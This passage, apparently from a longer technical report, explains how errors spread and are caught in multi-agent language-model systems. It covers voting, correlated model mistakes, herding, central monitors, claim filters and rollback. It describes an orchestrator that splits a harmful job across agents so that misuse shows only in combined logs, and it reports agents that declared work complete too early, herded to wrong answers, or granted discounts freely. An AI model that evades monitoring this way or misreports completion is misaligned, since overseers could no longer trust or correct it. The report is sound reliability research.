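A reviewer that rewrites the work can also spoil it. Barrak recorded how often the critic turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. On the exam questions, the reported percentages work out to 41 answers repaired and 7 spoiled out of 789 for GPT-4o, 21 and 2 out of 789 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16 and 10 out of 526 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts are not a fair ranking of the models, because each critic received work from different colleagues and so had a different number of errors to repair. But all three spoiled some right answers, so a company should count both kinds of change before it lets a reviewer edit anything.

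A reviewer also has few errors to correct when the model is already strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.4% on the exam questions when working alone and 93.5% in a structured chain of three copies.

### Self-review

An agent that rechecks its own work has the same knowledge and blind spots as before, and it can also see its first attempt. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model plays Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

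At one move, the instructions called for the only legal move that left disk 1 in place. The agent found three such moves because it treated disk 2 as free when disk 1 was on top of it. It flagged the mismatch, writing "Is there a mistake?", then went through the pegs again and found the same three moves. It kept repeating this check until it chose a wrong move and reached the length limit. Its self-review detected that something was wrong but could not find the mistake, because every recheck repeated it. The agent used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. A stronger model would handle that position easily, but the same weakness would still matter on problems at the edge of the stronger model's ability.

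Even so, self-review can work better than discussion among copies of the same model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared isolated self-correction with debate among such copies, and self-correction did better. On hard tests, the debating team often did worse than a single model working alone. A second reviewer is useful when, unlike a copy of the first agent, it runs on a different model or has different information.

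### Voting on very small steps

Voting relies on repeated attempts instead of a better judge. Meyerson and colleagues applied it to Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh GPT-4.1 mini agent, which received the standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

For each move, the system sampled answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. Ordinary code counted the votes, treating answers as the same only if they matched exactly. Before counting, the code discarded any answer that reached a limit of 750 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) or was in the wrong format, for example a position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, but discarding them worked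 better because they were often a sign of muddled reasoning.

The chance that voting picks the right answer has a simple formula if only two answers are in play, each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one, and since one of them eventually wins,

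P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p = 0.99, the formula gives these results for 1,048,575 moves:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a move goes wrong | Expected wrong moves in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

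Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. When its answers were short, GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of around one in 1,000, lower than the table assumes, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost of a whole run with each candidate model and chose GPT-4.1 mini, which they calculated would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made few errors on single moves but cost too much per answer to be worth using.

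The method depends on small steps. If each agent made m moves before the vote, all m would have to be right for its vote to count towards the correct answer. In the paper's formula, cost grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99 and the same lead, giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as giving it one.

Many tasks do not divide as neatly as the puzzle, which has a single correct answer at each move and a known strategy that every agent received. In the document chain, the company could use voting to check the extractor's figures and the calculator's totals, but it could not check the letters this way because two good letters rarely match word for word.

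### Steps that mislead every voter

The calculation assumes that every step is equally easy and that votes fail independently. If one step in 100,000 misleads every voter, a run of 1,048,575 moves contains about ten such steps, and all of them end in an error whatever k is. On a step where the wrong answer is more popular but not unanimous, a larger k makes an error more likely. When each vote is right with probability 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10.

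The million-step run came close to such a failure. In an earlier trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs never had an error on the same move, which suggested that errors were independent. In the full run, however, move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read one list backwards. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, when they should have moved disk 2.

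Luck may have helped the right answer here, because the mistaken agents split their votes between two wrong ones. Some wrote disk 13 at the start of the new list, and others wrote it at the end. Both positions put a larger disk on a smaller one, so a few more lines of code could have rejected them immediately, without using a model. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to find out how far language models could get without that kind of help, since a short program can solve the whole puzzle. A company has no such reason to leave out these checks.

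Discarding suspicious answers reduced shared errors more than it improved average accuracy. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average much. Removing them and the malformed answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same problem for machines in a 1956 paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. He considered three copies of a signal, each wrong with probability η, feeding into a part that outputs the majority. That part also fails, with probability ε, and then outputs the opposite. The result is wrong with probability

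ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A machine can repeat this arrangement over many layers. If ε is 1% and the signals start out mostly right, the error rate settles at about 1%. If ε is more than one-sixth, the error rate drifts to 50%, and the output carries no information about the original signal. Redundancy therefore works only when the parts are reliable enough, and even then the result is no more reliable than the part that takes the vote. In the million-step experiment, ordinary code counted the votes and practically never failed. A team whose orchestrator reads several answers and picks one is limited by the orchestrator's error rate.

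### How often language models share mistakes

Von Neumann also assumed that parts fail independently. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that people trust three engineers who separately approve a bridge because each might notice what the others missed. Designers often extend that trust to several AI agents, even though language models learn from similar text by similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are, using two large sets of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time in the second, compared with 33%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same developer, and between more accurate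 models even when they came from different developers. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong, and on some of them every model gave the same wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if every model is wrong, a vote that selects one of their answers must also be wrong. In a pool of 67 models, every model missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no such vote could score above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%. A company that measures how often two of its agents fail together can therefore badly underestimate how often all of them will. Because the 5.2% is based on only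 17 missed problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Faulty answer keys may account for part of these results. If the key to a question is wrong, every good model is marked wrong for the same answer, which would make accurate models look more alike. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since models also share errors on tasks that do not depend on a single key.

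Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that each voter is better than chance and votes independently. When voters' errors correlate, the number of independent votes that n voters are worth is roughly

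n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli included many items on which people disagree, so the correlation may be lower for plain facts.

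In the letter example, a second reviewer that also caught 80% of errors would find 8 of the 10 wrong letters that got past the first, if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, it would find about 5 and reject as many as 45 more good letters.

### Whether different models help

Choosing reviewers from different developers is the obvious remedy, but the gain seems to be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same fixed claims. If the two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

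p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured in the models' written answers, both would accept 2.1%.

They also used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, this share depends on individual error rates as well as correlation, and a more unusual reviewer may be less accurate. A company choosing a second reviewer should probably care more about its accuracy than about who developed it. Diversity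 still has some value, since Chen found that a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from one model when the members were equally good.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The designer asks each reviewer about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more than 72. If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The method misses consistent mistakes, where a reviewer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. For example, two agents that misread the German invoice would accept €1.25 and reject €1,250, so the method would not detect their error.

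### Agents that follow the majority

Agents make correlated errors even when they never communicate. If they can see one another's answers, they may also copy them, so ten matching answers can come from a single agent's judgment.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated a well-known experiment on human listeners, using populations of language-model agents instead. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some populations saw a running count of earlier recommendations. In those populations, the results moved away from the agents' independent preferences, on average about nine times as far as in the human experiment. When the songs also appeared in order of popularity, the shift was about four times the human one. In that condition, for all 13 models,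 the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to the music and downloaded it. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were in order of popularity, so the newest models may herd even less. Songs have no correct ranking, so the experiment shows how a consensus can form without regard to quality, but not how often a team would settle on a false answer.

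In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes models that passed a simple visual test when working alone but gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents switched to another agent's answer most often when they had little confidence in their own and the other agent seemed confident. Instructions in the prompt hardly changed this, so a designer cannot expect to fix it by telling agents to think for themselves.

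A group can even agree on something that its members would individually reject. The research group NERDS (2026) describes experiments in which copies of one model met in random pairs and earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some populations settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured, and populations of the same model could reach opposite outcomes just because they differed in size. Unanimity in such a group is evidence of how its members interacted, but very little evidence of the word's merits.

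Discussion sometimes helps. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found that communication improved their accuracy on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. On political statements, where no answer is objectively correct, communication often moved the groups to the political right. One likely reason for the difference between mathematics and the other cases is that an agent can check a mathematical argument once another agent has stated it. The figure 1.25 comes with no such argument, so an agent without the invoice can only decide whether to trust it.

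A designer can prevent copying by collecting every agent's answer before showing any agent the others' answers, as the million-step system did. If the agents then discuss their answers, the record of their initial answers still shows how many reached the result independently.

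## Overseeing the network from a central point

A check at a handoff examines one message, so it can miss errors that show up only when several messages are compared. Suppose a shop lets each of its three agents refund up to €500, and a customer with one broken washing machine gets €400 from each of them. Each refund is within the limit, so only someone who sees all three can notice that the shop has paid out €1,200 for one machine.

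### Errors that only a wider view reveals

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, explains the advantage of a central view with a definition from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Two states of the network are indistinguishable to an agent if they give it the same inputs. The agent knows a fact only if the fact is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the real one. Each refund agent gets the same inputs whether or not the other two have paid, so none can know about the triple refund. A hub that receives all three outputs can know about it, provided the outputs name the customer.

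A hub can also find contradictions by comparing agents' reports. If one agent reports that a supplier's bill was paid in March and another reports that the same bill is still unpaid, each report may pass a check on its own. Together, the reports show that at least one agent is wrong, but the hub needs outside evidence to determine which.

When many copies make the same mistake, a central count can reveal it much sooner than local counts can. Suppose that 1% of the document company's letters go wrong for various reasons. An office that sends 1,000 letters a day then expects 10 bad ones, give or take about 3. If misread German invoices add 2 more, the office's total of 12 is still within normal variation. Across all 40 offices, the same fault raises the total from 400 to 480, well beyond the normal variation of about 20. The calculation assumes that the other errors are independent and that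 somebody adds up the counts.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a similar experience with a large team of coding agents. Its engineers logged every message, action and command output, and used the logs to investigate why the agents were not behaving as expected. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, major problems tended to recur across many agents. For example, many agents interfered with one another by running the same command for restoring files at the same time.

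Agents can also pass a case in a loop even though each handoff looks reasonable to the agent making it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 agents, where a technical agent passes a customer's case to account management, which finds a technical question in it and passes it back. The company expects 2% of cases to need three agents, but the pooled records show 18% going round in loops. A program can find these loops by treating each handoff as an arrow and looking for closed paths. A local check could also catch a single loop if each case carried a list of the agents that had already handled it. The central record also shows that the loop is common, which suggests a fault in how the company divided the work.

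Someone can also divide a harmful job into pieces that are each acceptable. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sends each piece to a different agent, so that the harm is visible only in the agents' combined logs. A company can combine only the logs of agents it controls. If one piece goes to another company's agent, the monitor can read the request and the reply but not the work in between.

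Seeing every agent's output does not help a central hub much when all the agents accept the same error. In the German invoice example, all four agents accept the misread figure, so the hub finds no contradiction unless it also reads the invoice or compares the amount with an earlier order.

### Orchestrators and monitors

Central oversight can use an orchestrator that all work passes through. The orchestrator can stop errors from reaching other agents, but every task has to wait its turn. The alternative is a monitor that reads the network's logs while the agents keep working. This causes less delay, but an error may already have spread by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

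A monitor needs a shared record of the run. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that without one, agents may act on inconsistent views of the task, and failures will be hard to locate. *ResonAct* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses the stream of messages and tool calls to track progress, whether agents still have the context they need, and whether their tools work. Predefined policies then match each diagnosed fault, such as a repeated step or a lost conversation history, with an intervention.

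*PrefixGuard* (2026) addresses the case where nobody has listed the faults in advance. Its monitor learns from records of past runs to estimate, from the first part of a new run, whether that run is likely to fail. The records are often labelled only with final success or failure, so the monitor must also learn which early patterns predict failure.

Some evidence suggests that logs contain useful warnings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent teams and found that in most of them, the log already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if acted on. In about a third of the runs, a fault was detected but the response never removed it. In one part of the data, nearly half of the runs ended only because the surrounding software cut them off.

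These results suggest that a monitor needs the power to act as well as a good view of the network. They don't show how well a monitor would work in practice, because the study looked only at failures. The same warning signs may appear in many successful runs, which a monitor would then interrupt needlessly. The researchers also used AI tools to label the faults, and they leave checking those labels against human ones to future work. They recommend controls such as reading evidence that the working agent ignored and rechecking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings. A reviewer at a handoff could do some of this without seeing the whole network.

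### A comparison of five designs

Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how an orchestrator affects a team's results. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a design and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, Minecraft crafting, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same across designs and matched the total reasoning-token budget at an average of 4,800 per trial.

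They compared these designs:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs at the end.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another for three rounds.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their work before combining it.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

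In the table below, overhead is the number of extra turns compared with a single agent. The failure ratio is the design's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the success rates. The last column gives a separate measure from the paper, trace-level error amplification.

| Design | Success rate | Overhead | Failure ratio | Trace-level measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
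| Independent | 0.370 | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The success rates seem to leave out the software-repair and command-line benchmarks. The single agent's scores on the other four (0.349, 0.629, 0.318 and 0.568) average 0.466.

On average, the centralised team succeeded about as often as a single agent, but took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. Their budgets may have been less equal than described. The single agent's success per token was 3.1 times the team's, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget excluded some messages.

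The orchestrator's effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Its 81% gain on financial analysis and 50% loss on crafting nearly cancel out, and it made almost no difference to web research (+0.2%) or office work (−1.2%). Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the software-repair and command-line benchmarks.

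The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The relevant term in the model is the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. Its p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, was 0.004 in the basic analysis but rose to 0.105 when the researchers allowed for results on the same benchmark being related. They call the effect of the single agent's score by itself their most robust result, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for a team.

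Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, gained more from teamwork on web research. Their average success rate was 38% for a single agent, 46% for a decentralised team and 47% for a centralised one. The statistical model predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but it was best for none. The advantage of centralising a team depends on the task and the AI model, so a company would do better to test both kinds of team on its own work than to rely on the statistical model.

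The company also has to decide where to put its strongest model. Kim and colleagues tested both arrangements on the web research benchmark, pairing a strong and a weak model from the same developer. A weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.21 with OpenAI's models, 0.42 with Anthropic's and 0.23 with Google's. The reverse arrangement scored 0.19, 0.37 and 0.18. The differences are small for a benchmark of 100 questions, but they all favour spending more on the workers than on the orchestrator.

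### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In a Google Research blog post from January 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. They described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. These trace-level figures are easy to misread as meaning that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

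That is impossible. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

Banu derives another limit that does not depend on the single agent's score. If a job has n parts and fails when any part is wrong, its chance of failure is at most the sum of each part's chance of being wrong. So n agents with the same error rate can multiply the failure rate by at most n. The independent teams had three agents, so their limit is 3.

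In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change and each makes an error 10% of the time. The change fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent's part. If a central reviewer catches half of the errors, the failure rate falls to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, or 1.43 times the single agent's rate. The reviewer makes a real difference, but both multiples are much smaller than 17.2 and 4.4.

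Banu nevertheless describes the 17.2 figure as a ratio of failure rates. An earlier version of the Kim paper, with 180 configurations, defined it that way. In the later version, the figures come from an analysis of tokens in run records, and the ratio of failure rates is a separate, task-level measure.

That task-level ratio averages only 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other team designs (see the table above), but it varies a lot between tasks. With an orchestrator, the failure rate fell from 65.1% to 36.9% on financial analysis, a ratio of 0.57, and rose from 43.2% to 71.8% on crafting, a ratio of 1.66.

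It is unclear how the trace-level measure relates to a team's results. In the statistical model, it had no significant main effect on success (p = 0.658). It did interact significantly with the single agent's score (p = 0.022), and higher values were associated with lower success where single agents already did well. But the researchers gave each design a single value and used it for every model and benchmark, so their analysis cannot separate the measure's effect from the effects of other differences between the designs.

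### Central checking and peer discussion

The study's counts of specific types of error are more useful for comparing central oversight with discussion between equals. In a contradiction, an agent asserts something and its opposite, or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its premises. Numerical drift is a buildup of rounding or unit mistakes that puts a figure off by more than 5%. An omission leaves out something established earlier, and a coordination failure is a misread message or a conflict over who does what.

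| Type of error | Single-agent baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | Not given |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | Not given |
| Coordination failure | Does not apply | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Peer discussion and central checking both reduced errors, and most of the benefit seems to come from having another agent look at the work. Discussion cut omissions from 24.1% in independent teams to 11.2%, and an orchestrator cut them only a little further, to 8.3%. The orchestrator did better than discussion on contradictions and omissions, where it helps to see everything side by side, but no better on numerical drift, which another agent can check one calculation at a time.

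Hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with direct messages between agents, did not get the benefits of both methods. They had more numerical drift than independent teams and by far the most coordination failures. Adding direct messages to a network with an orchestrator gives agents more ways to misunderstand one another.

Kim and colleagues report that designs with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, but their overall success rates were close to the single agent's. The effort of coordinating probably offset much of the gain, as it did in the crafting tasks.

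### When all work waits at one gate

Cursor used far more coding agents than the three or four per team in that study. In one project, hundreds of them spent about a week building a web browser. At first, all agents had equal roles and coordinated through one shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock on this file for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting. The agents also avoided difficult tasks, since none was responsible for the whole project.

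Giving one lead agent that responsibility solved many of these problems but eventually created others. In one version, the lead agent planned the work, handed out tasks, reviewed code, combined the results and decided when the job was finished. It began to pause at random, stop other agents and declare the project complete too early. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many roles at once. When such an agent fails, it harms everything that depends on it. Similarly, in experiments by Xie and colleagues, an error planted in the hub of a star network spread to every agent.

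Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. The team later reached a peak of about 1,000 changes an hour without an integrator. At that rate, a single integrator would have to finish each change in 3.6 seconds.

Even a gate that is fast enough on average causes delays when work arrives at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, λ items arrive per hour and the gate can handle μ items per hour. If μ is larger than λ, an item spends an average of

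1 / (μ − λ)

hours waiting and going through the gate. With 1,000 changes an hour, a gate that needs an average of 3 seconds per change would delay each one by 18 seconds. If it needed 3.5 seconds, the delay would be about two minutes. A company can add more gates, but each would then see only part of the work, so the gates would need a shared record to keep the central view.

Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. In the final design, planners hand out tasks and can appoint subplanners for parts of the project. Each worker changes its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that requested the work one report covering what it did, its concerns and any unexpected findings. These reports still pass information to agents with a wider view of the project, but workers do not have to wait for a central agent to approve every change.

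The company also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote one another's work. Lin reports that without the rule, the error rate stayed small and roughly constant as agents fixed problems they came across. Lin suggests that another agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and fix the remaining errors before a release.

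This is one company's account of its own system. It gives no error rate and no controlled comparison with the integrator, and Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use. Errors are also easier to catch and fix in software, where tests reveal many of them and a later change can undo an earlier one. The document company cannot take back a letter once a customer has read it, so it would need its final check before each letter goes out. But it could follow Cursor in keeping a central log to find repeated faults while removing the central gate.

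### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a manager agent in a small shop at its offices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model called Claudius at first ran the shop alone and at a loss, giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions.

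Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the full price of an item. So the drop in discounts overstates how much the manager improved the shop's finances. The approval figures alone do not show how many of its decisions were wrong, since some customers may have deserved a refund.

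The manager also missed problems that Claudius missed. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights, the two agents kept each other talking for hours about "eternal transcendence". A separate monitor could have stopped the conversation after a few repetitive messages, but the manager was taking part in it.

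Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to both agents running on the same model. This explanation fits the evidence that similar models make correlated errors, though the experiment did not test a manager running on a different model for comparison.

A fixed procedure helped more than the manager did. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. This was a local check against outside evidence, and Anthropic counts it among its most effective changes. The shop's finances improved over the same period, but Claudius also received newer models, better tools and a display of what each item had cost, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change.

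## Containing an error and tracing it to its source

Once an error is found, somebody still has to keep other agents from using the wrong claim, undo the work that already depends on it, and work out which component to repair. Stopping the spread is urgent, but finding the cause can wait for better evidence, so a company may contain an error long before it finds the source.

### A filter that works claim by claim

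Most checks pass or reject a whole message, which is wasteful when a message contains nine correct claims and one wrong one. Xie and colleagues, who developed the spread model, also built a filter that sits between agents and treats each claim separately:

1. A language model splits an outgoing message into single claims, each of which somebody could check by itself.
2. The filter compares each claim with a shared record of what the team has confirmed so far. A claim that follows from the record counts as confirmed, and one that conflicts with it counts as contradicted. All other claims are uncertain.
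3. The filter's budget determines what happens to uncertain claims. The cheapest mode labels them as uncertain and lets them through. The middle mode verifies only those from agents that many others rely on, such as one that combines results. The strictest mode verifies all of them, by looking for outside evidence and asking a language model to judge it.
4. If the message contains a contradicted claim, the filter holds the message back. It sends the claim to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request for a rewrite.
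5. The agent gets a limited number of attempts. After that, the filter removes any claims that still contradict the record and forwards the rest, with a warning on those that are still uncertain. Without this limit, an agent that kept repeating its mistake could block the team indefinitely.

In the document chain, the extractor's claim that an invoice is for €1.25 starts out uncertain, because the record contains nothing about that invoice. The mode that uses the fewest resources passes the figure to the calculator with a label, which the calculator may ignore. The strictest mode searches for evidence first. If it finds a purchase order for €1,250, it returns the claim to the extractor. If it finds no evidence either way, it also passes the figure on with a label.

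The filter acts locally, on one message at one handoff, but it relies on a central record, so a mistake in the record affects the whole team. If the filter confirmed the wrong figure of €1.25, it would later reject the correct one as a contradiction. Xie and colleagues therefore tested how often different models confirm claims that the record does not support. GPT-4o-mini confirmed 20.5% of these claims, and the small specialised model they chose confirmed 2.3%. The percentages fit a test of only about 52 claims, of which the small model confirmed five, one of them wrongly.

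### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues tested the filter on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, with 20 tasks of each kind and one software framework for each topology. They inserted one false claim into every run. They stated it plainly in a third of the runs and presented it in a way meant to win the agents' trust in the rest. The table below gives the share of runs that ended with a usable result free of the false claim, and the average cost of those runs.

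| Defence | Usable and free of the false claim | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by each agent | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 11% | 19,900 | 99 s |
| Filter, cheapest mode | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Filter, middle mode | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Filter, strictest mode | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

The mode that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. In the LangGraph star, it cut the spread model's transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07. The strictest mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens to gain another five percentage points.

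Self-review appears to use few tokens partly because the token counts leave out the 68% of its runs that ended badly. If those runs used about as many tokens as the others, self-review used about 40,000 tokens per good result, compared with 24,000 for the filter that used the fewest.

The whole-message guard shows why splitting messages matters. It kept the false claim out of the final product in 79% of runs by replacing entire suspicious messages with a placeholder, but this usually left later agents without the material they needed.

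The 32% for self-review averages two very different results. Self-review succeeded in 73% to 97% of runs, depending on the framework, when the claim was plain, but in only 1% to 19% when it was disguised. Plain claims seldom reached the final product even without a defence, so self-review had little to fix, and a company that worries mainly about ordinary mistakes may gain little from it despite the high success rate. In LangGraph, a plain claim got through in at most about 12% of undefended runs of any one kind of task, but in 27% of runs with self-review, so reviewing may have made things worse.

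Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the filter one at a time. Without the step that blocks messages and sends claims back, the filter protected 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and used nearly five times as many tokens. Without the checking step it protected 14.4%, and without the splitting step 40%. These runs probably used mainly disguised claims, since undefended teams resisted most plain ones but only 2.2% of undefended runs were protected here. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a warning does little good if the message still goes through.

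The success rates for the full filter are harder to apply elsewhere. Xie and colleagues planted every error and built the knowledge base that the filter used for verification. A company's own sources may cover its errors less well. More checking also did not always help. In LangGraph, each of the three modes protected only 76.7% of runs against one type of disguised claim.

### Going back to a clean state

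A filter stops a wrong claim from spreading, but it does not repair work that agents have already built on the claim. For that, the system needs *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a run's state, including its messages, files and memory. *Rollback* means restoring a checkpoint from before the error and continuing from there.

The document company could save a checkpoint at each handoff. If the writer makes a mistake, the company restores the checkpoint after the calculator and repeats only the last two steps. If the extractor misreads the invoice, all four steps have to run again, and the extractor needs new information, such as a note that the invoice uses German punctuation, or it will probably misread the figure again.

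Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment called ChainSWE that indicates how much it helps to start from a clean state. Coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a copy of the code in which the earlier bugs had been correctly repaired, but only 36.5% when they started from whatever the earlier work had left behind. This difference probably overstates the benefit of rollback, because the experimenters had a correct repair for every earlier bug. A company that rolls back gets only the state before the mistake and still has to do the work correctly.

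DeltaBox, a 2026 system that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, can now save and restore an agent's working environment in milliseconds, but saving the complete state is harder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how completely a state could be restored, using 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

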